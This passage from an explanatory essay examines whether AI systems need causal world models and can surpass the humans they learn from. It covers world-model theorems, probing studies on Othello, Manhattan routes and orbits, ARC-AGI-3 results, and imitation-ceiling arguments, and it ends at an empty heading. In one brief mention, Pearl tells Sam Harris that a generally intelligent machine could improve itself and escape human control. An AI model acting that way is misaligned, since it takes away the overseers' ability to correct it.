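Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition and the formula's guarantee did not apply. The average error still fell with depth at about the rate the formula suggests. This is encouraging, because real systems also tend to fail completely at a few tasks while doing well on most. However, each agent had an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it does not show that an agent without one would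 develop one during training.

### New goals and new environments

An agent can do well at every goal in one environment without knowing all the causes at work there. Suppose a robot presses a button. Six times out of ten, the room is warm and a fan is running at the next step. The other four times, the room is cool and the fan is off. The button may start a fan heater, which warms the room, or it may start underfloor heating, and the warmth then sets off a cooling fan.

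The robot can plan for any goal that involves the room and the fan without knowing whether a fan heater or underfloor heating warms the room. To warm the room or get the fan running, it should press the button, which it can expect to work six times out of ten. But if somebody unplugs the fan, the robot needs to know the heat source to predict whether the button will still warm the room. It will with underfloor heating, but not with a fan heater.

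Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A table of transition probabilities is enough for new goals, but when two variables change at the same time, the table usually can't show which one affects the other. If the robot could unplug the fan itself, the table would include the results, and the robot would know which variable affects the other. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge shrinks as an agent can act directly on more things.

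In the other direction, Richens and Everitt found that an agent that can cope with every change of environment, even if it has only one goal, has enough information to find the best decisions for other goals involving the same variables. Premise 1 covers both long tasks and changed conditions, and the need for a causal model comes from the changed conditions. Passing every test in an unchanging laboratory would therefore not show that a system has a causal model.

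### Agents that gamble or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees the complete state of its environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Santiago Cifuentes proved that neither assumption is necessary, with some qualifications.

It is harder to infer a world model from an agent's choices when the agent chooses at random. An agent that decides every either-or goal by coin toss will pick the better option half the time, so its failure rate is never above 0.5, yet its choices give no information about a world model. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its limit on the error is also looser than the original theorem's. For $P = 0.5$, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the largest possible error is about 0.19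 instead of 0.105. At a depth of 5,001, it is about 0.013 instead of 0.0105, so the difference matters less for long tasks.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent does not choose at random. Suppose the robot at the sticking door can aim either for the door to open on the first push or for it to stay shut for $s$ pushes in a row. If $P$ is 0.3, the door opens on the first push with probability 0.3, stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343, and stays shut four times in a row with probability 0.240. The best robot therefore chooses the run of failures when $s$ is at most three and the first-push opening when $s$ is four. From that switch, the questioner can infer that $P$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent's choices therefore contain a model if it is competent at fairly long sequences like these, even if it is not competent at a vast range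 of complicated goals.

The result for agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random after its first choice, since it has no deadline and will eventually reach the right place. It may never find out that it has reached its goal. It only needs to bet correctly at the start, which requires knowing the probability.

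Cifuentes points out two ways the result could fail. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. If delay also counts against the agent, wandering at random may no longer be the best strategy, and the proof may fail. Most human tasks have deadlines, and people usually check the results through imperfect observations. The extended theorem therefore leaves open how much an agent must know about hidden parts of the world to succeed at such tasks.

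### Having a model and using it

In both theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved that an agent plans with its model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An enormous list of goals with the right first action beside each would contain the same information. But nobody could write such a list for a complicated environment without already knowing how the environment behaved, so the theorems still count against Brooks's hope of avoiding models altogether.

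Both theorems show that a competent agent must have a world model. The argument that AI would surpass people also needs the converse, that an agent with an accurate model will be competent. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what position each legal move leads to, as well as Magnus Carlsen can. Carlsen would win mostly because he is better at choosing among those moves, and chess programs beat him for the same reason. A system with an accurate model still has to find a good plan, and computing one can take far too long.

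*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) makes some progress on planning for changed environments. It describes an agent that has a causal model but does not know how its environment has changed, or exactly what state it is in. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of state and change, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The paper proves that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the value of the best plan keeps a mathematical form that existing planning methods rely on. Those methods can therefore still work when the change is unknown, although they may be slow.

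The theorems give premise 2 some support, because a model that an agent learns for one set of goals can serve others. Richens and colleagues suggest that to master some sets of simple tasks, an agent must learn enough to handle, in principle, any well-defined goal in the same environment. They think this could help explain why AI systems sometimes acquire abilities they weren't trained to have. They also suggest that simple navigation tasks with no second chances could have led animals to develop world models, without special pressure from social life or scarce food.

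The restriction to "the same environment" matters, though, because a model helps only with the variables it covers. The theorems also define an agent only by which action it takes for each goal, so a thousand specialists and a dispatcher who sends each goal to the right one would count as a single agent. Goldfeder and colleagues could therefore accept everything Richens and colleagues proved and still expect ability to be divided among specialised parts.

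Neither theorem refers to human ability. Richens and colleagues intend their conclusion for any agent, natural or artificial, so it applies to human experts as well as machines. Suppose an expert had a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 51, and a machine had the same failure rate at a depth of 5,001. The machine would need a far more precise estimate of each probability than the expert's success requires. At the same failure rate, longer tasks require a better model, and the formula has no threshold, at the expert's level or anywhere else, where this stops. But the formula doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine.

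The same result means that an agent can be reliable at long tasks only where it can learn how its environment behaves. Richens and colleagues add that where it can't learn enough in advance, it has to learn as it goes, at the speed the world responds. They expect these restrictions to be tighter in realistic environments than in the simple ones their proof covers. Even a simple environment with 30 yes/no features has about a billion states. No learner could try every action in all of them, so it would have to find rules that hold across many states. The theorems do not explain how a learner finds such rules.

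## Whether current systems learn causal structure and world models

A network that learns from text or game records may pick up general rules about how its world works, or only a large collection of shortcuts that work on familiar examples. If premise 1 is right, a system that is competent enough must have learned the general rules. Researchers check for these rules by trying to read the state of the world from the numbers inside a trained network, testing whether its behaviour fits a single coherent world, or putting it in an unfamiliar world to see whether it discovers the rules.

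### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it in a line between two of their own. The model was trained on lists of squares, such as A4 or H6, from 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the board or the rules.

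The network's first choice of move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. In games it had never seen, this copy's first choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

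They then looked for the board with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. Their probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer of the network, compared with about 26 per cent for the same method on an untrained network. A simpler probe, which could only add up the numbers with different weights, was wrong on at least 20 per cent. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the network does hold the board in a form this simpler kind of probe can read. The simpler probe worked when it was trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. A probe can therefore fail even when the network holds the information, because researchers are looking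 for it in the wrong form.

Even a successful probe may find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues tested for this by altering the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its record of the board to choose moves.

The Othello network comes close to having a world model in the strict sense, which requires more than a record of the current position. To keep the board correct from move to move, the network has to work out which discs each move turns over. However, the world it models is very small, and it learned nothing about how to win.

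### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's behaviour fits one coherent world. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random wandering.

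All three networks almost always suggested a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could tell different places apart, and whether they treated two routes to the same corner alike. A driver who goes north and then east may reach the same corner as one who goes east and then north, and anyone with a map would know that both can continue along the same routes. The researchers also forced detours by replacing one turn in ten, on average, with the legal turn that the network rated least likely.

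| Training routes | Recognised the same place | Told different places apart | Valid routes after detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Nearly shortest | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even the best network recognised the same place only half the time. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted that network's directions, and the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that the networks had not recovered the map of New York.

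The network that learned from aimless journeys did much better than those that learned from efficient ones, probably because efficient routes leave out many possible turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Recordings of experts show what to do in the situations experts get into, but not what happens in others.

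In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-wandering network and found a good map after all. They inserted the network's internal signal for one intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The correct intersection's signal grew most for 77 per cent of the streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93 per cent.

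The network failed mainly because it lost track of where it was. Its signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for its current position weakened on long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The signal for another intersection could then become stronger than the correct one, and the network would choose a turn that was legal there but not at its real position. It made fewer illegal moves when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal.

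A network can therefore fail the same tests either because it has no map or because it has a good map but misuses it. The networks trained on efficient routes may still have poor maps. The directions are wrong in both cases, but the remedy is different, since a network that loses its place needs to track its position better rather than learn more geography. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with different training and found that adding layers, which help a network keep track of a changing position, improved results substantially.

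### Planets and forces

A map shows which places connect, but premise 1 also requires a system to learn causes. To look for causal learning, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to continue the planets' orbits, which it did almost perfectly. They then tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

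Vafa and colleagues gave the trained network some correct values of the force and had it predict the rest. A separate program then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas left out the distance between the bodies. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for each task instead of one law.

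*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study presented the data. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own label, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers instead and added small errors to the training data to teach the network to recover from its own mistakes.

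When the new network was given 100 earlier positions, it still did not learn forces. It learned the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit and continued it, much as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When the researchers gave it only the two latest positions, its internal numbers matched the force almost exactly. They chose two because two are enough to predict the next position with Newton's laws, so their knowledge of physics helped the network find the law.

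The network that fitted ellipses also predicted positions further ahead more accurately, because a long record of positions reduces the effect of small errors. Nothing in its training favored using forces. Understanding forces would help if a second star passed through the solar system, because the planet would leave its ellipse and a forecaster could add the new star's pull. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which a system needs a causal model because it must cope with changed conditions.

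### Recalling causes and inferring them

Large language models have an advantage over these small networks because they were trained on text about Newton, but this makes their causal knowledge hard to test. A model that correctly answers whether altitude affects temperature may have inferred it from evidence, but the answer probably appeared many times in its training text. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that language models could pick the cause from a pair of named variables 97 per cent of the time. This task mostly tests recall, which is useful to a doctor or an engineer but doesn't help identify a cause that nobody has written about.

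A test of inference has to remove the familiar names. Suppose A and B each tend to occur with C but are unrelated to each other. If there are no hidden common causes, C must be an effect of both. If A caused C and C caused B, for example, A and B would normally be related too. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 language models on problems of this kind and found that they did little better than chance. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems, but the contrast between the two results shows how much scores depend on the choice of test.

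Vafa and colleagues included a small test of three leading models from 2025 in their study of orbits: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and it can't show how later models would do.

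None of these tests lets the model gather more information. A scientist unsure what the numbers meant would ask for another measurement or run an experiment.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can discover the rules of a new world by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, released it in March 2026. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but receives no instructions and must work out what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that players would need only basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The first level teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

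Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on the first attempt. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore means only that some people can solve each one. An average person would not complete them all. For each level, the standard of comparison is a fairly good player, such as the third most efficient of the four or five people who finished it.

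The score compares the number of actions that player took, $h$, with the number the system takes, $a$. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the person needed 20 actions and the system needs 40, the level earns 0.25, and if the system needs 200, it earns 0.01. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the person scores

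$$\frac{(1+2+3) \times 0.25}{15} = 0.1$$

or 10 per cent. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40 per cent in this case.

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.50 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation published that figure in a revised paper in April; the first version had ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, with 0.37 per cent. If every game had five levels, a system could score 0.5 per cent by matching the person on the first level of one game in 13 and finishing nothing else. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's model under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another.

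A system that finished every level would score 62.7 per cent if it used about 26 per cent more actions than the person, and 30.16 per cent if it used about 82 per cent more. A system could also earn these scores by matching the person on many levels and failing the rest. A score of 62.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The foundation considers the score from its Standard harness, 62.7 per cent, the fair comparison with other developers' models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps from earlier turns. One screen contains 4,096 squares, and a long game produces more screens than a model can easily hold at once. The difference suggests that GPT-6 Astra could often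 work out the rules but had trouble remembering what had happened, rather like the taxi network that had a map but lost track of its position.

The format may also explain part of the low score in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, with short strings in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, although it had scored 0.40 per cent on the official test. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions could not reproduce every spatial puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception was not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game when Duke University researchers supplied a specially built harness. On another game, the same harness left the score at zero. Some combination of format, memory and strategy was evidently holding the models back,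 and a single score can't separate their effects.

Practice on similar games could also have raised the later scores. The foundation believes similar practice raised scores on its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The 55 games behind the official ARC-AGI-3 scores are not public, and the designers made them different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. A high score would then reflect broad preparation for this kind of game more than an ability to handle anything new.

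Even so, the rise from under 1 per cent to at least 62.7 per cent in six months removes what had looked like strong evidence that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. The rise is weaker evidence that they have surpassed people. The test compares them with members of the public and counts only actions in the game, so a model can do any amount of calculation between moves without lowering its score. The overall score is also capped at 100 per cent, so it can't measure how much better than people a system might be.

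The games are also much easier to experiment on than most of the real world. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so the player never has to work out whether a change would have happened anyway. A mistake wastes only a few actions, and the player can restart the level. Somebody studying a disease has to deal with hidden common causes, patients whose condition changes for unrelated reasons, and experiments that take years. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn from its own interventions when they are quick and their effects are easy to see.

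### Systems designed around world models

Some researchers doubt that language models are the best way to go further, and build systems that mainly predict what happens next in a physical or simulated world. One of them is Yann LeCun, whose former employer, Meta, released V-JEPA 2 in 2025. As LeCun recommends, it learned to predict compact descriptions, first from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2 could move specific objects on command without having seen them before, but that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop models that apply more widely.

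Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or program can move around in. It generates each new image from the previous ones and the user's actions, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. It therefore predicts the results of actions, but it has no goals and makes no plans. Its developers hope that other systems can practise in the worlds it generates.

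Dreamer 4, another 2025 system from Google DeepMind, does plan to reach goals. It learned a model of the computer game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model without playing the real game. Finding diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning this way. But it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, while practised players find diamonds routinely.

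People also tend to need much less experience than current systems. Florida requires a learner driver to complete 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is unfair to the machine because the learner has already spent 16 years watching objects move and learning to control a body. A system that needs far more practice than a person can still become a better driver.

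The table compares these systems with the leading language models.

| System | What its developers trained it to do | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Predict text, then complete tasks that earn rewards | Very wide, including writing, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict a compact description of what happens next in video, including the results of a robot's actions | Recognising and predicting events in video, and short robot tasks such as moving an object |
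| Genie 3 | Generate the next view of a scene after each action | Many kinds of scene, but no goals of its own |
| Dreamer 4 | Predict a game and practise inside the prediction | Minecraft |

The systems that can do the widest range of tasks were not designed to learn causes. But Zhu points out that text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a program that learns to predict text also gets practice at predicting the results of actions. Training on tasks with rewards then exposes it to the results of its own actions. Systems designed around world models remain narrower. Even MuZero, which plays several board games better than any person, needs separate training for each.

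Systems that learn explicit world models may be narrow because of their training data rather than because they learn world models. Developers have had far more text to train on than recordings of robots, and text covers far more subjects. The distinction between systems trained on text and systems that learn explicit world models is also becoming less clear. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program to model each unfamiliar game, so a system without a built-in world model can produce one when a task requires it.

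Premise 1 is about what a successful system has to learn, whether or not its developers planned for it to. The Othello and taxi experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next move can learn a model of its world. The planet experiments show that it may learn no more about the causes than the task requires. Current language models probably fall between these results. They can discover the rules of small, well-behaved worlds, but there is much less evidence that they can infer new causes in a world with hidden variables and slow experiments.

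If GPT-6 Astra has no real world model and wins unfamiliar games with a very large stock of shortcuts, as a critic might argue, then shortcuts can take a system much further than premise 1 allows. The lack of a world model would then be a poor reason to expect machines to stay below human level. A stronger objection is that success in small games does not carry over to settings where experiments are slow and causes are hidden.

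## Whether a learner can pass the people it learned from

Language models have recently learned to work out the rules of small games by playing them, but most of their knowledge of the world comes from text written by people. If the imitation ceiling is real, premise 3 is false for these systems, however much text and computing power their developers give them.

### The case for a ceiling

The argument starts from how developers first train a language model. The program reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. It then receives a penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to the word the author actually wrote. If authors choose word $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the average penalty in bits is

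$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$$

A model's average penalty in training is lowest when its probabilities match those of the people who wrote the text. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who write about a question repeat a popular mistake, and 30 per cent give the right answer. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.88. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 2.37, so training would push this more accurate model back towards the mistake.

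Pearl's further objection concerns where a language model's causal knowledge comes from. He used to say that machine learning could not get past the level of seeing. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether ChatGPT had changed this, he said it had, because he had not allowed for training text in which people have already written down what happens when somebody intervenes. He compared the result to learning from teachers who had never done an experiment and had got their own knowledge from books.

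In Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), Pearl told the podcaster Sam Harris that language models summarise models people already have instead of discovering them from data, and that more data and greater scale would not change this. For example, a language model usually learns about a treatment from what doctors concluded from hospital records, rather than from the records themselves, and those doctors already had a model of the disease. In another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl proposed a test. The system would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and could run some experiments, but it would have no access to anything people have written on the subject. He thinks today's language models would fail.

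Pearl does not apply this limit to machines in general. Harris asked him whether a generally intelligent system, built on any platform, could improve itself and escape our control. Pearl said yes, and added, "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream." He also told The Peterman Post that he saw nothing to stop a combination of language models and causal reasoning from reaching general intelligence. In 2023 he had described how he expected general AI to become smarter than scientists, by choosing its own experiments and revising its theory in small steps. So Pearl accepts premise 3 for a machine that can learn causes for itself, but he doesn't think reading is enough.

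Pearl's test is harder to pass than it looks, because human scientists also rely on other people's articles. He replies that a baby finds out which toys make a noise by playing with them, without articles. But he also thinks people are born with a template for causal models, which they then update. What a language model learns from text might serve as a similar template.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the machine learning researchers David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton write that imitation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the text that could still improve a strong system, and that this text doesn't contain theorems and technologies people haven't yet discovered. They suggest that a system trained on the best human reasoning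 of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Training these systems to agree more with the experts of their day would not have taken them beyond those explanations, because people moved beyond them by testing their ideas against the world.

Silver and Sutton see a second limit. Developers often train a chatbot further on people's ratings of its answers. If a rater can't see why an unusual plan is good, the rater marks it down and the system learns not to suggest it. Silver and Sutton accept human feedback that reports a result, such as someone eating a cake and saying it was good, but an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting the result. The distinction matters because people can often recognise better work than they can produce, just as many people who can't bake know which of two cakes they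 prefer.

They propose that systems instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions, which Physics World likened to a baby exploring its world. Pearl's baby with the toys learns in much the same way.

### Predicting people and being one

Some people accept that training rewards models for matching human text but deny that this limits them to human ability. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find its factors to predict what comes next. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product, as the model would have to.

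Scientific papers pose the same problem. Researchers can write a results section by running the experiment and recording what happened, but to predict that section, a model would have to predict the experiment's outcome from the text that comes before it.

The popular mistake also has a different effect if the model can tell authors apart. Suppose specialists always give the right answer and everybody else makes the mistake. A model that can identify a specialist from the previous paragraph can predict both groups almost perfectly, and its penalty falls from 0.88 to nearly zero. To do this, it has to represent the right answer, the wrong answer and who believes which. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who works out which errors her character would make and can play them convincingly without being as prone to error herself.

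Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings. He said a good enough model could therefore work out, just by being asked, how someone wiser than anybody in its data would behave. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

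One difficulty with this, which readers of Yudkowsky's post raised, is that we can't judge how well anyone does a task from how hard it is. People predict what their own eyes will see next, and although that task isn't capped at human ability either, we do it only well enough to get by. A language model can lower its penalty for a long time by learning grammar, common facts and habits of style, which help on every page, before it gains much from learning to factor large numbers. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was still less intelligent than people in many ways.

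The other difficulty is that Sutskever's imaginary genius wrote none of the training text, so training never corrects the model's guesses about what such a person would say. The model may therefore produce what ordinary authors think a genius sounds like. By 2025 Sutskever was saying that developers could no longer rely on scale, and Transformer quotes him as saying that it was "back to the age of research again".

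The predictor argument is still a good answer to the claim that the training method limits a model to human ability. A model that had reached human level would still get lower penalties by improving. We can't tell from the argument how much improvement to expect, which depends on the data, the network and the computing power.

### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

The simplest way past one's teachers is to let them vote. Three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, reach the right verdict by majority with probability

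$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority verdict will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 30 per cent of the questions, their majority verdict can't be right more than 70 per cent of the time, however many judges there are. This is true even though each judge would still be right 60 per cent of the time overall if they were right on six in seven of the other questions.

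A language model can produce the result of this kind of vote without anyone organising one. Its probabilities reflect how often writers in its training data chose each word. A setting called *temperature* controls how the model uses those probabilities to pick words. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with its given probability, so it makes the writers' mistakes about as often as they do. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the most probable word, which amounts to a majority vote.

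In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network can play chess better than the people it learned from. They trained networks called ChessFormer to predict moves in recorded games, using only players below a certain rating. At low temperatures, where a network almost always plays the move it rates most likely, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played better than any of those players. For example, if 40 in 100 weak players find the best move in a position and the other 60 split evenly among six worse ones, each worse move is chosen by only 10 players. A network that plays the most common move will then play the best one, although a typical player misses it more often than not.

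*Transcendence* also reports that the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to pass them. This is probably because better players blunder less and their remaining mistakes are more alike, since certain traps are hard for everyone at that level to see. If so, voting helps less as the players the network learns from improve, and it would help least with the best human players. The Decoder concluded that the study showed errors cancelling out, with no evidence of new abstract thinking.

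Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a more extreme version of the effect. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, which a network couldn't already know, and simulated experts who each had most of the facts wrong. A network trained on the writing of 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Each question had many possible wrong answers, so about 20 experts agreed on the right one while the other 80 mostly disagreed with one another. On yes/no questions, the wrong answer would have won nearly every vote. At a temperature of 1, the network's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

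Real experts often make the same errors, and Abreu and colleagues describe two further mechanisms that can help when they do. The first, *skill selection*, depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of their text on their own subject, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of the statements on either subject are right. A model that reproduced this mixture would outscore both experts without any voting. If both experts wrote equally often about each subject, the model would score 60 per cent, the same as they do.

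Abreu and colleagues proved a general version for two experts, $a$ and $b$. A model that reproduces their mixture can pass both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a$ is how well expert $a$ does on a question, $g_a$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote, and the average is over all the questions in the test. The condition requires that people who know more about a question tend to write more about it. People who are confidently wrong and write a great deal would break it.

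The second mechanism, *skill generalisation*, combines facts that no single person knows all of. If one author knows which company built a bridge, and another knows where that company had its head office, neither can say which city the bridge's builder was based in. A network that has learned both facts, and how such facts fit together, might be able to answer even though nobody who wrote its training data could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this is more likely when combining facts is a simpler solution for the network than memorising every answer.

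All three mechanisms can take a system past the best individual among its teachers. The case that a system can pass an organised group is weaker, because a group can also vote, refer questions to specialists and combine its members' knowledge. A model's advantage is that it is trained on far more text than any committee could read, and can combine facts from subjects whose experts never meet. It still can't get from that text a measurement that nobody has made.

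### Search and self-play

A system can escape this restriction by producing its own data. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with random moves and played against itself. For each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program then explored possible continuations of those moves. If a move the network rated highly led to a loss a few turns later, the search shifted towards other moves. After each game, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had selected and to predict the actual winner.

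This is also a kind of imitation, but the network imitates the results of its own search. As the network improves, the search starts from better suggestions and looks further along the lines that matter, which gives the network better results to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

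Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to AlphaGo Zero when the two played. This is direct evidence that matching people and playing well are different goals, and that a system can play better by giving up the goal of matching people.

AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go built in, so its search could compute exactly what position a move would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), searched with a model it had learned. That model predicted only the rewards, promising moves and likely result that the search needed, not the full board. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was already stronger than any human at all three board games. A learned model can therefore be accurate enough to support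 planning beyond human level, at least in games.

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, only gets a machine to "level one and three-fourths". In his view, it can learn that one chess move works better than another but can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried. That is true of a program that keeps a table of past results, but less true of MuZero, whose model lets it evaluate a move it has never made in a position it has never seen. Pearl's criticism is stronger when conditions change. If someone changed how knights move, MuZero would need more practice, while a person could adjust after hearing the new rule once.

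Silver and Sutton accept that this generation of systems did not progress from simulations, which have one precise reward, to real problems, where the goal is often unclear. Developers turned to human text because it covered far more subjects, but Silver and Sutton say that systems then lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

### Rewards for answers that can be checked

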